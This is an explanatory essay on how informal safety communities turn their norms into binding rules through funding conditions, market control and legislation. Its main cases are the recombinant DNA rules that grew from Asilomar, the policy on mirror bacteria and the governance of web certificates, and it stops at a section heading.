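# How safety movements without legal standing turn ideas into binding rules

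## What it takes for a group with no legal existence to bind anyone

Some of the safety rules that now apply to biology laboratories, websites, software makers and AI developers began as informal norms among people with no authority to make rules. Scientists, programmers, security researchers and campaigners worked out, in meetings and on mailing lists, what a careful person in their field should do. Each of these groups was a diffuse community, meaning that its members shared a concern and some norms but had no single organisation that could act for all of them. A diffuse community cannot sign a contract, go to court, hold money or pass a law, but anyone who breaks some of these norms today risks a fine, a lost grant or exclusion from a market.

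A group with no legal existence can bind people when a body that already has the power to punish them, such as a funding agency, a browser maker or a parliament, adopts the group's text and enforces it. A full explanation also has to cover why the enforcer agreed, what happened to the wording along the way, and whether the people who now face the penalty had any say.

### Legal persons, and how to borrow one

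A legal person is an individual or organisation that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A human being is one automatically, and a company becomes one by incorporating. In many countries, people do not create a new legal person merely by acting together. British lawyers call such a group an unincorporated association, and a report by the Scottish Law Commission, which advises on reform of Scots law, sets out the consequences. The association cannot make a contract, so its officers or members make it and may owe the money themselves. It cannot own a building, so individuals hold the title as trustees, and someone must transfer the title again when a trustee dies or leaves. When a member pays for a drink at the club bar, the other members are giving up their shares in the drink in return for the money, because the club has no legal capacity to sell anything.

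Unincorporated groups are still common, and in October 2008 they made up 12,768 of Scotland's registered charities, or 54.7%. The law is also inconsistent about their non-existence, since under British statutes they can be taxed and can commit crimes. Some continental European countries give an association legal personality once it registers, and a model Act in the United States does so for associations that meet certain criteria. The Commission wanted something similar for Scotland: automatic personality for any non-profit association with at least two members and a written constitution, unless the members opted out. But the constitution would have to state, among other things, who may join and how the members choose their managers. A diffuse community such as security researchers could not meet that requirement, because nobody has settled who counts as a "security researcher" and nobody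 can speak for all of them.

The usual workaround is for some of the people involved to set up a legal person or use an existing one. Money is often the reason. The South Australian Department of Human Services warns local groups in its guidance page *Unincorporated associations* that many grant programmes, particularly government ones, accept applications only from incorporated bodies.

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, is a well-documented example of a group that borrows a legal person. Its constitution states that in most jurisdictions the project cannot hold funds or property directly. Other organisations therefore hold them in trust, and for years the only one was Software in the Public Interest (SPI), a body that its founders created in the United States for the purpose. Under the constitution, SPI has no authority over Debian's decisions, technical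 or otherwise, and Debian has none over SPI except on the use of the property that SPI holds for it. SPI does keep a narrow veto over that use, because it is legally answerable for what it does with the money. *Resolution 2007-02-28.iwj.1.jrk.1* (2007) notes that Debian's leader has primary responsibility for deciding how to use the assets, but adds that SPI's board "cannot and will not delegate" its own judgement on whether a use meets SPI's charitable purposes. Any group that borrows a legal person should expect a similar limit.

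Incorporation gives a group little power over outsiders. SPI can own a server and pay a bill, but it cannot fine a stranger who ships dangerous software. Apart from suing over its own property or injuries to itself, a private organisation can hold people only to what they have agreed with it. Incorporation is also not strictly necessary. The CA/Browser Forum has "no corporate or association status" under its *Bylaws*, yet it drafts many of the rules that browser makers enforce for the certificates that identify websites. A norm needs an enforcer who controls something that the rule-breaker wants or cannot escape.

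### What makes a rule binding

A rule is binding, as the term is used here, if breaking it brings a penalty that the rule-breaker cannot refuse. Soft law, by contrast, consists of written norms, such as guidelines, codes and pledges, that no court will enforce as they stand. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and certification programmes among its forms, and calls such measures inherently imperfect because government cannot directly enforce them. The pause that a group of scientists proposed in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments was soft law, since a biologist who ignored it risked colleagues' disapproval but no court penalty.

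Between a pledge and a criminal statute there are many intermediate cases, and it helps to have a scale. The one most used in the study of international agreements comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*. They score a rule on three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Obligation is the extent to which the rule legally commits those it addresses. At the top is unconditional language with a plain intent to be legally bound; lower down come recommendations from bodies without law-making authority, and at the bottom texts that expressly deny any legal effect.
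- Precision is how clearly the rule defines what people must or must not do. At the bottom of the scale nobody could determine whether a given act complies.
- Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can vary separately. With a precise rule such as "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour," the legislature decides in advance what is unacceptable, while "Do not drive recklessly" leaves that decision to a court after the event. Such vagueness works where courts can build up precedent, so Abbott and colleagues treat a vague rule with strong delegation, such as American antitrust law, as virtually equal to a precise one. They also distinguish precision from strictness, since drivers who usually do 50 may slow down more for a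 sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a 55-mile limit.

To illustrate the scale with an invented example, suppose hobbyists who build home battery packs agree on their mailing list that nobody should sell a pack without a cut-off that stops charging at 60 °C. A large online marketplace later refuses to list packs without one. A legislature then acts, in one of two possible ways.

| Version of the battery rule | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What a seller risks |
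|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing-list guideline: cut-off at 60 °C | Low | High | Low | Criticism from other builders |
| Marketplace lists only packs that cut off at 60 °C | Low: no law requires the cut-off | High | Low: the marketplace judges for itself | Loss of most customers |
| Statute: cut-off at 60 °C, with an agency and courts to apply it | High | High | High | Fine, recall |
| Statute: "adequate" cut-off, with the same agency and courts | High | Low | High | Fine, recall, if the agency finds the cut-off inadequate |

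The hobbyists' text is the same in the first and third versions, but the third adds obligation and delegation. Abbott and colleagues similarly point out that an explicitly non-binding declaration between states can have exactly the same content as a treaty. The fourth version is as much a law as the third, but it omits the number, so the hobbyists no longer control what the rule requires. An agency might read "adequate" as 60 °C, or as whatever the largest manufacturer already does. A community that cares about the substance of its norm therefore has reason to check how precise the wording is when the norm becomes law. It may still lose by insisting on a number, if the number turns out to be wrong and only the legislature can change it.

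The marketplace row shows a gap in the scale. Abbott and colleagues define legalization by the features of rules and procedures, leaving out enforcement and compliance so that they can ask whether legalization improves compliance. On their terms the marketplace's policy is barely legalized. It still binds a seller who depends on the site, and may constrain that seller more than a statute that an underfunded agency rarely applies. Assessing a rule therefore requires measuring both how law-like it is and whether anyone can impose serious consequences for breaking it.

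### Six routes from norm to penalty

The communities in the cases that follow reached an enforcer by one or more of six routes.

- Funding condition: a body that gives grants makes the norm one of its terms, and recipients who break it can lose the money.
- Control of a market: a firm that decides which products reach customers admits only those that follow the norm.
- Imitation by regulators: an official body copies the norm into its own guidance or decisions, with or without crediting the people who wrote it.
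- Reference to a standard: a law states a general requirement and points to a technical standard for the detail.
- Statute: a legislature enacts the norm, or some version of it, directly.
- Treaty: governments commit themselves to the norm by agreement with one another and then apply it at home.

The first two can work without any new legislation. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples, for instance, are internal documents, but Abbott and colleagues note that they become legally binding once a loan agreement incorporates them. A borrower that doesn't want to follow them has to decline the loan. Journals have similar power over scientists. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, an article on how law lags behind technology, cites stem-cell research, where scientists who want to publish in a top journal have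 to show that they follow agreed research standards. No court enforces this requirement, but a researcher whose career depends on publication can hardly treat the standards as optional.

Routes can also follow one another. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a binding treaty whose commitments were mostly too general to enforce. The much more precise Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Abbott and colleagues also note that non-binding declarations can change what states and others expect of one another, and that harder agreements sometimes grow out of those expectations. They take no position on whether international rules generally harden. Some regimes don't change for decades, and others become softer, as when countries moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

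On every route, the people who wrote the norm give up some control over it. An agency or court with delegated authority has its own interests, as Abbott and colleagues point out, and conditions on the grant of authority only partly restrain them. States that delegate can at least write such conditions, but a diffuse community usually cannot because it is not a party to the loan, the marketplace's terms or the treaty.

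### Reasons to accept a rule

Scharpf (2003) writes in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that beliefs about a government's legitimacy lead people to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid the official sanction. Without such beliefs, a government must either accept being ineffective or become a police state. On this account, the need for justification grows with what a rule takes away, so a rule that closes a laboratory or ends a business needs much more justification than a technical convention that burdens nobody much.

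Scharpf distinguishes two grounds on which people in modern democracies accept rules. Input legitimacy, "government by the people", comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, "government for the people", comes from policies that solve the problems the governed share. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) argued that this left out the process between the two. Schmidt used the term throughput legitimacy for the quality of that process, including whether decision-makers are accountable, whether outsiders can see what is going on and whether organised groups can get a hearing.

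The battery rule can have all three kinds of legitimacy. It has input legitimacy if householders and sellers voted for the legislature that passed it. It has throughput legitimacy if the agency publishes its draft test, invites comments and explains why it rejected some of them. It has output legitimacy if fewer houses burn down.

Scharpf and Schmidt disagree, at least in emphasis, about how the parts fit together. Scharpf thinks that strength in one does not fully make up for weakness in another, and that they often trade off. For example, safeguards against abuse create more points at which someone can block useful action. Schmidt thinks that improvements in one can reinforce the others, and also concedes that the borders between them are fuzzy. A civic group that presses its concerns on officials might count as input, as throughput if it has a seat in the process, or even as output if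 its recommendation becomes policy. A community whose guideline becomes law fits that last case rather well.

Both were writing about the European Union, so their arguments apply imperfectly to private rule-makers. When an elected legislature sets up an independent agency, Scharpf notes, it specifies the agency's purposes and can later reverse its choices or end its independence. A marketplace that sets safety terms for its sellers has no such mandate. A parliament could still override those terms by law, but until one does, sellers are protected mainly by the existence of other marketplaces. A scientific community that writes rules for itself does better on input, unless the people the rules protect also need a vote. They often do, because a laboratory accident can harm people who never agreed to the precautions.

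### Which cases, and which are missing

In each of the seven cases that follow, the norm, or a substantial part of it, began among people who could not impose a penalty. Enough records survive to show who wrote the text and who had, or might gain, the power to punish a breach. Together the cases cover all six routes. Most succeeded in the limited sense that they ended with some binding rule. The exception is the campaign to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which has so far won no ban and is discussed alongside the campaign that led to the landmine treaty.

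The seven cases all needed a paper trail, which favors norms that became binding. A statute leaves drafts, debates and a dated official text, while a norm that a mailing list quietly abandoned leaves at most an archive that few people read. The cases can therefore show how a route works and where it distorts the original idea, but not how often the norms that start on it become binding.

*How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Gutierrez and Marchant, describes a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI, all published by the end of 2019 and assessed against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised, according to the Carnegie Council article. This doesn't show that two-thirds failed. Some may have had private mechanisms, some were very new, and a norm with no mechanism of its own can still be enforced by someone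 else, as the stem-cell standards were. Many of the programmes also came from governments and international organisations, which do have legal standing. But the figure probably makes soft law look better than it is in one respect, because it covers only norms that somebody wrote down and published. There is no figure for the rest.

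## Recombinant DNA: from a scientists' moratorium to a condition of federal funding

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists assemble from pieces of more than one organism, usually to copy it inside a bacterium. In the early 1970s some of the first biologists to make it worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They paused part of their own work in 1974, and by mid-1976 their precautions had become rules that American laboratories could lose their grants for breaking. The rules lasted because a government funder tied money to them, although many people cite the episode as proof that scientists can govern themselves.

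### A letter and a pause, 1973-74

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned the experiment that first caused alarm. His group wanted to see whether *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells cancerous in a culture dish. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K12, which biologists generally believed could no longer survive outside the laboratory, but microbiologists feared that it might pass the viral genes to its wild relatives. Berg called off the work in early 1972. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, attributes part of the problem to the training of people entering the field, many of whom were biochemists who had never learned how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves.

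By mid-1973, joining DNA from different sources had become much easier. Herbert Boyer had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaving "sticky ends" that rejoin with any other DNA cut the same way. Stanley Cohen had shown that plasmids, small pieces of DNA that float inside bacteria, could carry foreign genes into *E. coli*. Boyer described the enzyme that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a closed meeting of about 140 scientists. One listener remarked that they could now join any DNA they liked. The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour on the last morning to discuss the dangers, but many people had already gone home. Those who remained agreed to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences for an expert panel. Singer and Söll then wrote to everyone who had attended, and only a slim majority wanted the letter made public. *Science* printed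 it on 21 September 1973.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a group of eight at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for one day in April 1974. Some of them thought that even suggesting a moratorium infringed a scientist's right to choose experiments, and they had almost no precedent. The nearest was a 1940 agreement among physicists to stop publishing nuclear results that might help Germany and its allies build a bomb. The group agreed to ask scientists everywhere to hold off from putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into plasmids that multiply in bacteria, and from splicing in the DNA of animal viruses. They could not agree about inserting random fragments of animal DNA, which covered far more research. In their letter, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, they also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical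 research, to set up an advisory committee and call an international conference.

The moratorium was not legally binding, yet the National Library of Medicine's online history, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, describes it as universally observed. It probably helped that the field was small and the pause temporary. Others also began to set conditions. A company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice with a shipment to Singer's laboratory, stating that it supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the experiments in Berg's letter. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and killed two people.

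### Asilomar, February 1975

The conference took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg led the organising committee, and the guest list came from its members' acquaintances. He asked the organisers and the chairs of three working groups for names, drew up a list of about 150 scientists and sent it back to them for comment. The 153 people who came included 133 molecular biologists (50 of them from outside the United States), 16 journalists and four lawyers. The organisers wanted industry represented because factory production would involve the largest quantities of altered organisms, and senior researchers came from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle.

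The organisers were less flexible about critics. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists. Beckwith could not come and suggested a postdoctoral researcher from the same organisation. The organisers turned the researcher down because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations. The journalists had to promise to stay for the whole meeting and send nothing to their editors until it ended.

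Nearly everyone accepted that there were hazards, but they disagreed about which experiments were hazardous. Some participants refused to call any experiment dangerous because they feared the pause would become a permanent ban. Others thought that governments would impose a ban if scientists seemed complacent. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. People who disagreed about whether the technique as a whole was safe could still agree that some experiments needed more care than others. Peterson's account of the final statement describes four levels of precautions, each adding to the one before.

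| Level | Example of an experiment | Added laboratory precautions | Organisms used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access; mechanical pipettes only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Safer strains as they become available |
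| Moderate | Copying primate DNA | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; filters on vacuum lines | Only strains weakened so that they multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Some work with highly dangerous microbes | Airlocks; showers and a change of clothes on leaving; filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

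The last column came from Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, who proposed breeding bacteria and viruses that would die outside a culture vessel. A laboratory could then make a mistake without releasing anything that would survive. Roger Dworkin, a lawyer at Indiana University, gave participants another reason to agree when he explained in a talk that the courts could hold scientists liable for harm and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces.

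Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, had made hybrids of SV40 and a human virus, and in 1972 had asked superiors whether it was safe to send samples to other laboratories, as scientific courtesy required. In a minority report at Asilomar, Lewis argued that nobody should do any recombinant work until there were more data on the risks. The working group on plasmids wanted to ban only the most dangerous experiments outright. Brenner forced a vote, and participants agreed, though not unanimously, to lift the general pause but not to do certain experiments even in the best facilities then available. These included work with known carcinogens, toxin genes and antibiotic-resistance genes, and growing potentially harmful hybrids in volumes of ten litres or more.

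### NIH writes the rules

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met immediately after Asilomar. Its job was to turn the conference statement into instructions that laboratories could follow. In mid-1975 it adopted a draft that many biologists considered weaker than the Asilomar agreement, partly because some members who favoured strict rules had missed the meeting. Berg and other Asilomar participants objected, 48 biologists at a workshop signed a joint protest, and newspapers reported the dispute. NIH then gave the redrafting to a subcommittee weighted towards cautious members, and the RAC tightened the text in December. The scientists who had started the process had no formal power over the draft, but NIH needed their cooperation and they still had the attention of the press.

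Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in July 1975, insisted on consulting the public as well, against the wishes of some scientists. He revived a dormant advisory committee of 20 people. Only four were scientists familiar with molecular biology, and one of those was a well-known critic of the research. The other members included two college students, two ethicists, a judge and a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs. NIH announced its meetings in advance, invited groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club, and answered each public comment. Meanwhile, the biologists who were observing the moratorium grew restless, and a colleague warned Fredrickson that they were "close to mutiny".

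NIH issued the Guidelines in June 1976 and published them in July. Every permitted experiment needed a physical and a biological rating. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers. The biological rating ran from EK1, the standard K12 strain, to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be so disabled that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required feeding the bacteria to animals to confirm the strain's safety. Because "safer strains" were now defined by a number, a local committee could check whether a given strain qualified.

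### What made the Guidelines binding

NIH had no statutory power to regulate, and the general counsel of its parent department warned that it could not make "rules" in the sense of federal law. That suited the scientists, who had asked for guidelines instead of regulations and preferred NIH to agencies with enforcement powers, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). NIH's leverage came from its grants, which paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects. Institutions had to accept the Guidelines as a condition of that funding.

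Today a university that receives NIH support for recombinant work must register an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) with NIH to review experiments, and must update the committee's details every year. Under the current requirements, which NIH (2026) compares with a proposed replacement, an IBC cannot lower a project's containment level without NIH's approval, and an institution must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. Some exposures require immediate notice. NIH relied on such committees from the beginning because it lacked the staff to inspect laboratories itself, so much of the daily enforcement falls to the researchers' colleagues.

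The condition also covers research that NIH does not pay for. The chapter of NIH's grants manual on *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* applies the Guidelines to all such research at an organisation that receives NIH support for any of it. If one university laboratory splices genes with an NIH grant and another does so with a drug company's money, both must follow the Guidelines. The drug company need not follow them if it does the same experiment in its own building and takes no NIH money.

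NIH and its parent department tried to narrow that gap in the late 1970s. Joseph Califano, the department's head, instructed the FDA to announce that it would approve the sale of products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the Guidelines. This gave companies a strong reason to comply from the start, but only if they needed the FDA's approval. The RAC also reviewed plans for large-scale production that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily. It had until then met in public, and now had to decide whether to close its meetings when companies presented trade secrets.

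The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, offers an explanation for the arrangement's success in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy. Most of the money for the research was federal in the 1970s, so researchers knew they could lose their funding if they broke the rules. But Walters also notes that industry spending on health research rose from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, overtaking federal spending of $13.4 billion. When funding shifts to industry in this way, grant conditions cover a smaller share of the research, unless something else extends them to privately funded work.

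### The Cline case

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. Both had thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. Fredrickson appointed a special committee of NIH employees to investigate instead of asking the RAC to judge the case. The committee found that Cline had broken both the Guidelines and the federal regulations that protect human research subjects. The penalties, which Walters describes as rather harsh, affected Cline's existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years.

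Cline's patients were outside the United States, but that did not protect him, because the penalty depended on who funded the research. It could work only against someone who needed NIH's money. The case also does not show how much force the Guidelines had on their own, since Cline had violated legally binding regulations too. Still, NIH had investigated and punished a breach of rules that began as a conference statement.

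### Cambridge and Congress

Critics who wanted decisions made outside NIH had more success in city halls than in Congress. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held long public hearings on the research and appointed an Experimentation Review Board of seven citizens from different neighbourhoods, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that required extra containment for recombinant DNA laboratories built there and monitoring of people's health. Several other cities followed, mostly with rules that added to the Guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law is true of Congress but not of these cities.

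A city can fine or close a laboratory even if it has no grant, so an ordinance can cover private work that a funding condition misses. Such an ordinance does not necessarily drive companies away. *A new social compact to grapple with "mirror life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) argues that Cambridge's ordinances gave firms stable rules and helped to attract Biogen, an early biotechnology company.

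Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and some members seemed ready to create a new agency for it. A statute could have covered private laboratories throughout the country, but no bill passed, partly because members disagreed among themselves and partly because scientists lobbied to keep oversight with NIH. The main national rule therefore remained a condition attached to grants.

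### The rules loosen

Between 1977 and 1978 scientists held further workshops on the hazards and generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true. Research had resumed under the Guidelines without any reported escapes, and Brenner's idea of disabled bacteria had worked. NIH moved experiments into lower risk categories, slowly at first. The 1976 text allowed for amendment but, according to Walters, set out no clear process for it, so proposals to relax the rules could look like attempts to break them. By 1979 Singer, who had helped raise the alarm, complained that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that the RAC was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulator.

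In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers went further and supported proposals to abolish the RAC and make the Guidelines a voluntary code. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, instead relaxed the rules again and kept the committee. By then about a third of its 25 seats were for non-scientists. By about 1982 most of the remaining oversight had passed to the local committees. Walters estimates that the whole exercise set the research back by two or three years at most.

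From the mid-1980s the RAC also reviewed proposals to put altered genes into human patients, the kind of experiment Cline had attempted too soon. It reviewed them case by case and in public, whereas the FDA reviewed the same trials in private. When NIH's director tried to abolish the committee in 1996, the American Society for Microbiology was among those who objected.

### Did Asilomar ask too narrow a question?

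Historians and social scientists have long argued that the scientists defined the problem before anyone else had a say. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on Cambridge's review board, wrote in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists had treated a dispute about the social control of research as a technical problem of containing microbes. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), which compares American and British policy, presents that narrowing as a way for leading scientists to keep control and links the later loosening of the rules to commercial pressure. Benjamin Hurlbut complained in a 2015 essay on Asilomar's legacy that people remember the meeting as a model in which scientists judge which future dangers deserve attention, while law and the public follow. The historian Charles Weiner said the meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends," in a remark quoted by GMWatch (2025), a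 campaigning website critical of genetic engineering.

At the opening session of the Asilomar meeting, the organisers set aside the questions of whether to do the research at all and how to keep it out of biological weapons. Peterson writes that the leading researchers wanted colleagues with wider concerns to raise them elsewhere, so that those disputes would not leave the decision to Congress or to agencies that might impose sweeping rules. People living near laboratories were not represented, which makes the meeting weak on input legitimacy. The Guidelines then adopted the meeting's categories, and later public consultation began from a draft that already assumed the research would go ahead.

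Berg replied on several occasions that human genetic engineering and the other uses critics wanted to debate were still far off, and that a meeting of a few days had to deal with the danger scientists had themselves raised. He has also credited much of the technology's eventual success to the early decision to err on the side of caution. Walters grants that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but considers both minor beside the fact that scientists disclosed a possible danger before anyone was harmed.

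That is a good defence of the agenda, and later history partly bears it out, since the RAC did take up human gene transfer when it became possible. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who chose the agenda. NIH in effect conceded that point by bringing in outsiders. Fredrickson consulted a judge, students and environmental groups within a year of the conference, and by 1979 non-scientists sat on the RAC itself. The critics' stronger claim, that Asilomar headed off outside regulation, is right about Congress but not about Cambridge, which regulated the research anyway. Even in Congress, the scientists' lobbying probably mattered more than the meeting did.

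The organisers of a 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to avoid the same criticism. The historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy brought together 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Participants spent the next three months drafting and endorsing separate texts, called entreaties, rather than a single conference statement. At least a tenth of attendees supported each of 27 entreaties, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Civil-society groups still rejected the event as closed to outsiders, in a statement that GMWatch reported, and several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but were not admitted. The format let participants publish more views, but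 it left funding agencies with 27 texts, some backed by only about 30 people, and no equivalent of the 1975 statement to copy into their rules.

### Mirror bacteria

One of the entreaties concerned a danger similar to the one in 1974. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet. *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 paper by Katarzyna Adamala, Deepa Agashe and 36 other scientists, estimated that this was at least a decade away and argued that nobody should do it. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make one in the long term.

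The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting-up that normally alerts the body, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues therefore argue that a mirror bacterium that entered through a cut or the gut wall might multiply unchecked. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and it would not necessarily starve, because many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

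They also rejected the solution scientists had adopted at Asilomar. A laboratory could build a mirror bacterium that needs an artificial nutrient to survive, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and anyone with the organism could remove it fairly easily. Even high-containment laboratories have accidents. They saw too little benefit to justify the risk, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell.

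David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for immune evasion is weak. In the BBC Science Focus article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he said that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could readily make mirror versions of others. Adamala and colleagues had already argued that nobody could spread such drugs through whole ecosystems. The disagreement about immunity is harder to settle because the decisive experiment would require a mirror organism, which Adamala and colleagues want nobody to make. Researchers can at least test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work.

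Even people who accept the warning about mirror cells disagree about which research to restrict. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell. Some researchers want one as a manufacturing tool, while others consider it too close to a living mirror cell. The 1974 group had the same trouble with random fragments of animal DNA, because the danger was unclear and a ban would have stopped much useful work.

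Most early responses were soft law. The 2025 entreaty asked that nobody create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that scientists and funders first make voluntary commitments, as a path towards government action. Some of the scientists behind the original warning wrote in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint would not be enough.

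The United States moved to a funding ban on 20 July 2026, 19 months after the warning. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in listed ways. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list. The policy does not cite the scientists' paper and carries out a presidential order about dangerous pathogens in general, so the paper's influence on the footnote is hard to measure. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the terms into their awards.

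The possible penalties are heavier than the one Cline faced. A researcher or institution can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so a false statement could expose them to a fraud lawsuit. But the policy doesn't mention the scientists' other requests, which were that governments prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. Its review of "potential" gain-of-function research might still cover some of this work.

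### Replacing the Guidelines

The same summer, NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines, which had grown out of Asilomar. It had already made the local committees more visible by requiring institutions to post the minutes of IBC meetings from June 2025 onwards (University of Maine, 2025). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, sets out a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines entirely. NIH took comments until 19 October, and the new policy would take effect six months after the final version is published.

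Since 1976, whether the rules cover an experiment has depended on the technique used, so they have covered a harmless bacterium with a spliced gene but not necessarily a dangerous natural one. NIH's draft would instead cover any biomedical laboratory research that involves a known or potential risk to human health and uses disease-causing agents, genetically modified organisms or cells, toxins or prions. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants. A single IBC member could approve some lower-risk work for the committee, which the current rules do not allow. Each committee would need at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Institutions would also have to put their incident reports online. Members of the public can currently obtain reports sent to NIH through a freedom of information request.

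The funding condition would also apply more widely. Any NIH grant, whatever its subject, would bring every covered experiment at the institution under the policy, including those funded by others. Laboratories with no NIH money would remain outside the policy. NIH only encourages them to follow the same principles, and it asked commenters how to persuade them.

The July policy on dangerous research has the same limit. According to a footnote, stopping all such work in the United States, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. Screening of synthetic DNA orders has the same gap, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* calls on Congress to close it using existing legislative text.

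## Web certificates: rules that browsers enforce

NIH can bind only the laboratories that take its money. Browser makers have wider power, because almost every website owner needs visitors to reach the site without a security warning. Browser makers use this power to control the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, and they take many of their rules from the CA/Browser Forum, a group with no legal existence.

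### What a certificate does

When someone in a café opens their bank's website, whoever runs the café's network could send back a convincing fake. Encryption alone would not help, because it would only give the customer an encrypted connection to the fake site. A web certificate deals with this by tying the site's address to a cryptographic key.

1. The bank generates a public key and a matching private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check whether a message came from the holder of the private one.
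2. The bank asks a certificate authority, or issuer, for a certificate. The issuer checks that the bank controls the address, for example by asking it to post a particular code there.
3. The issuer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to that address.
4. When a customer connects, the bank's server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
5. The browser checks the signature on the certificate and then encrypts the connection.

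The last step works only if the browser already has a reason to trust the issuer. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes how the browser checks this. The issuer signs the site's certificate with an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed by a root certificate that ships with the browser. The browser follows these signatures, and if they don't lead to a root on its list, it shows the visitor a full-page warning.

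Any issuer that browsers trust can certify any address, so one careless issuer endangers every website. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and made a false certificate for Google's addresses, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Few web users have heard of any issuer, so browser makers choose which ones to trust. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root program, with a list of issuers that their software trusts and rules for staying on it. Hurst counts 43 issuers in Google's program for Chrome.

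### A forum that cannot enforce its own rules

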